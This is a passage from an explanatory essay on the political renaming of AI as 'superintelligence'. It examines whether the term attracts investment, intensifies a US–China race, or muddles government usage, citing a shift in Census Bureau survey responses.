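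Both expectations could be right, since the word may sound like a threat to readers of Bostrom and like an advertisement to others. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle this, because they did not vary the name of the technology. Until someone does, claims that the word frightens or reassures the public are guesses. The November elections offer the White House little encouragement, since Bloomberg describes voters as still clearly unhappy with the technology, but five weeks is a short time for a new name to spread.

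### Whether it serves the industry

Critics of the industry suspect that companies talk about superintelligence to attract money and make ordinary products seem momentous. Meta's shares rose as much as 11 percent after Zuckerberg's prediction in July 2025, but the company had also just reported much better results than investors expected, which alone could explain the rise.

Safe Superintelligence looks like stronger evidence that the word attracts money, because investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had nothing to sell. But that summer Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which also had no product and didn't have the word in its name. Investors may have been paying mainly for famous researchers. Amazon and Alphabet also sell a great deal of AI and have kept the old term, even though the president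 has urged them to change it. If "superintelligence" reliably attracted customers, they would probably have adopted it already.

The stronger form of the criticism is about regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies got a White House ceremony and no new law, which suits them. But the administration had opposed strict regulation before it changed the name, so there is little reason to think the word caused this outcome.

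The word can also hurt the companies that use it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* justifies the ban it proposes partly by pointing out that leading companies say they want to build superintelligence. Zuckerberg has told his shareholders that superintelligence is on the way, so he can hardly dismiss it as science fiction.

### Whether it feeds a race

Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence, wins". In the word's older sense, this is a serious claim, because a country that controlled an ASI might gain a lasting advantage over every other. In the order's sense, it means much less, because many countries already have AI and will keep it. When a president uses one word for both, ordinary commercial competition can sound like a contest that no country can risk losing.

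It is unclear whether this has changed any decision. His administration had already put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in July 2025, more than a year before the order. The Free Press Journal reports that he argues against regulation because it might make the United States lose its lead over China, and he could make that argument about AI under any name. To show that the word made the race worse, someone would have to find a budget, a trade restriction or an early product release that would not have happened without it, and no such case has come to light.

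Campaigners draw the opposite conclusion from the same idea. They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, so rivals have a reason to stop together. The two sides disagree about whether that country could stay in control, and using a different word for the technology would not settle this.

### What happens when the word covers everything

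The fear that the label will become useless has the most evidence, though only inside the US government. An official there who writes "SI" might now mean a spam filter, GPT-6 Astra or a machine that outthinks every human expert. Anyone who wants to discuss the last has to describe it at length or find another name. A budget for "SI safety" could pay for any work on any kind of AI. That would fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of the field, but a reader couldn't tell from the budget whether anybody was preparing for ASI.

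The new name may also have affected government statistics. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and its questionnaire now says "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term was formerly "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK compares the results for 19 October to 1 November with those of the previous survey.

| Answer | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November |
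|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The share of businesses that didn't know rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the share answering "no" fell by almost as much. One would expect this if managers who knew they had no AI were less sure about "Super Intelligence". But the AI Observatory points out that the data files don't record when the new wording began or whether the two sets of results are comparable, and the bureau has not explained the rise. The bureau could find out whether the wording caused it by sending the old wording to a random half of the businesses in its next survey.

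Outside the government, the older meaning has survived so far. The Sanders–Casar bill has its own definition of ASI, and most politicians and several of the largest technology companies still call today's systems AI. A binding SEC rule would make that distinction much harder to maintain, because every listed company would have to use the same word for the software it sells now and the machine that Safe Superintelligence was founded to build.
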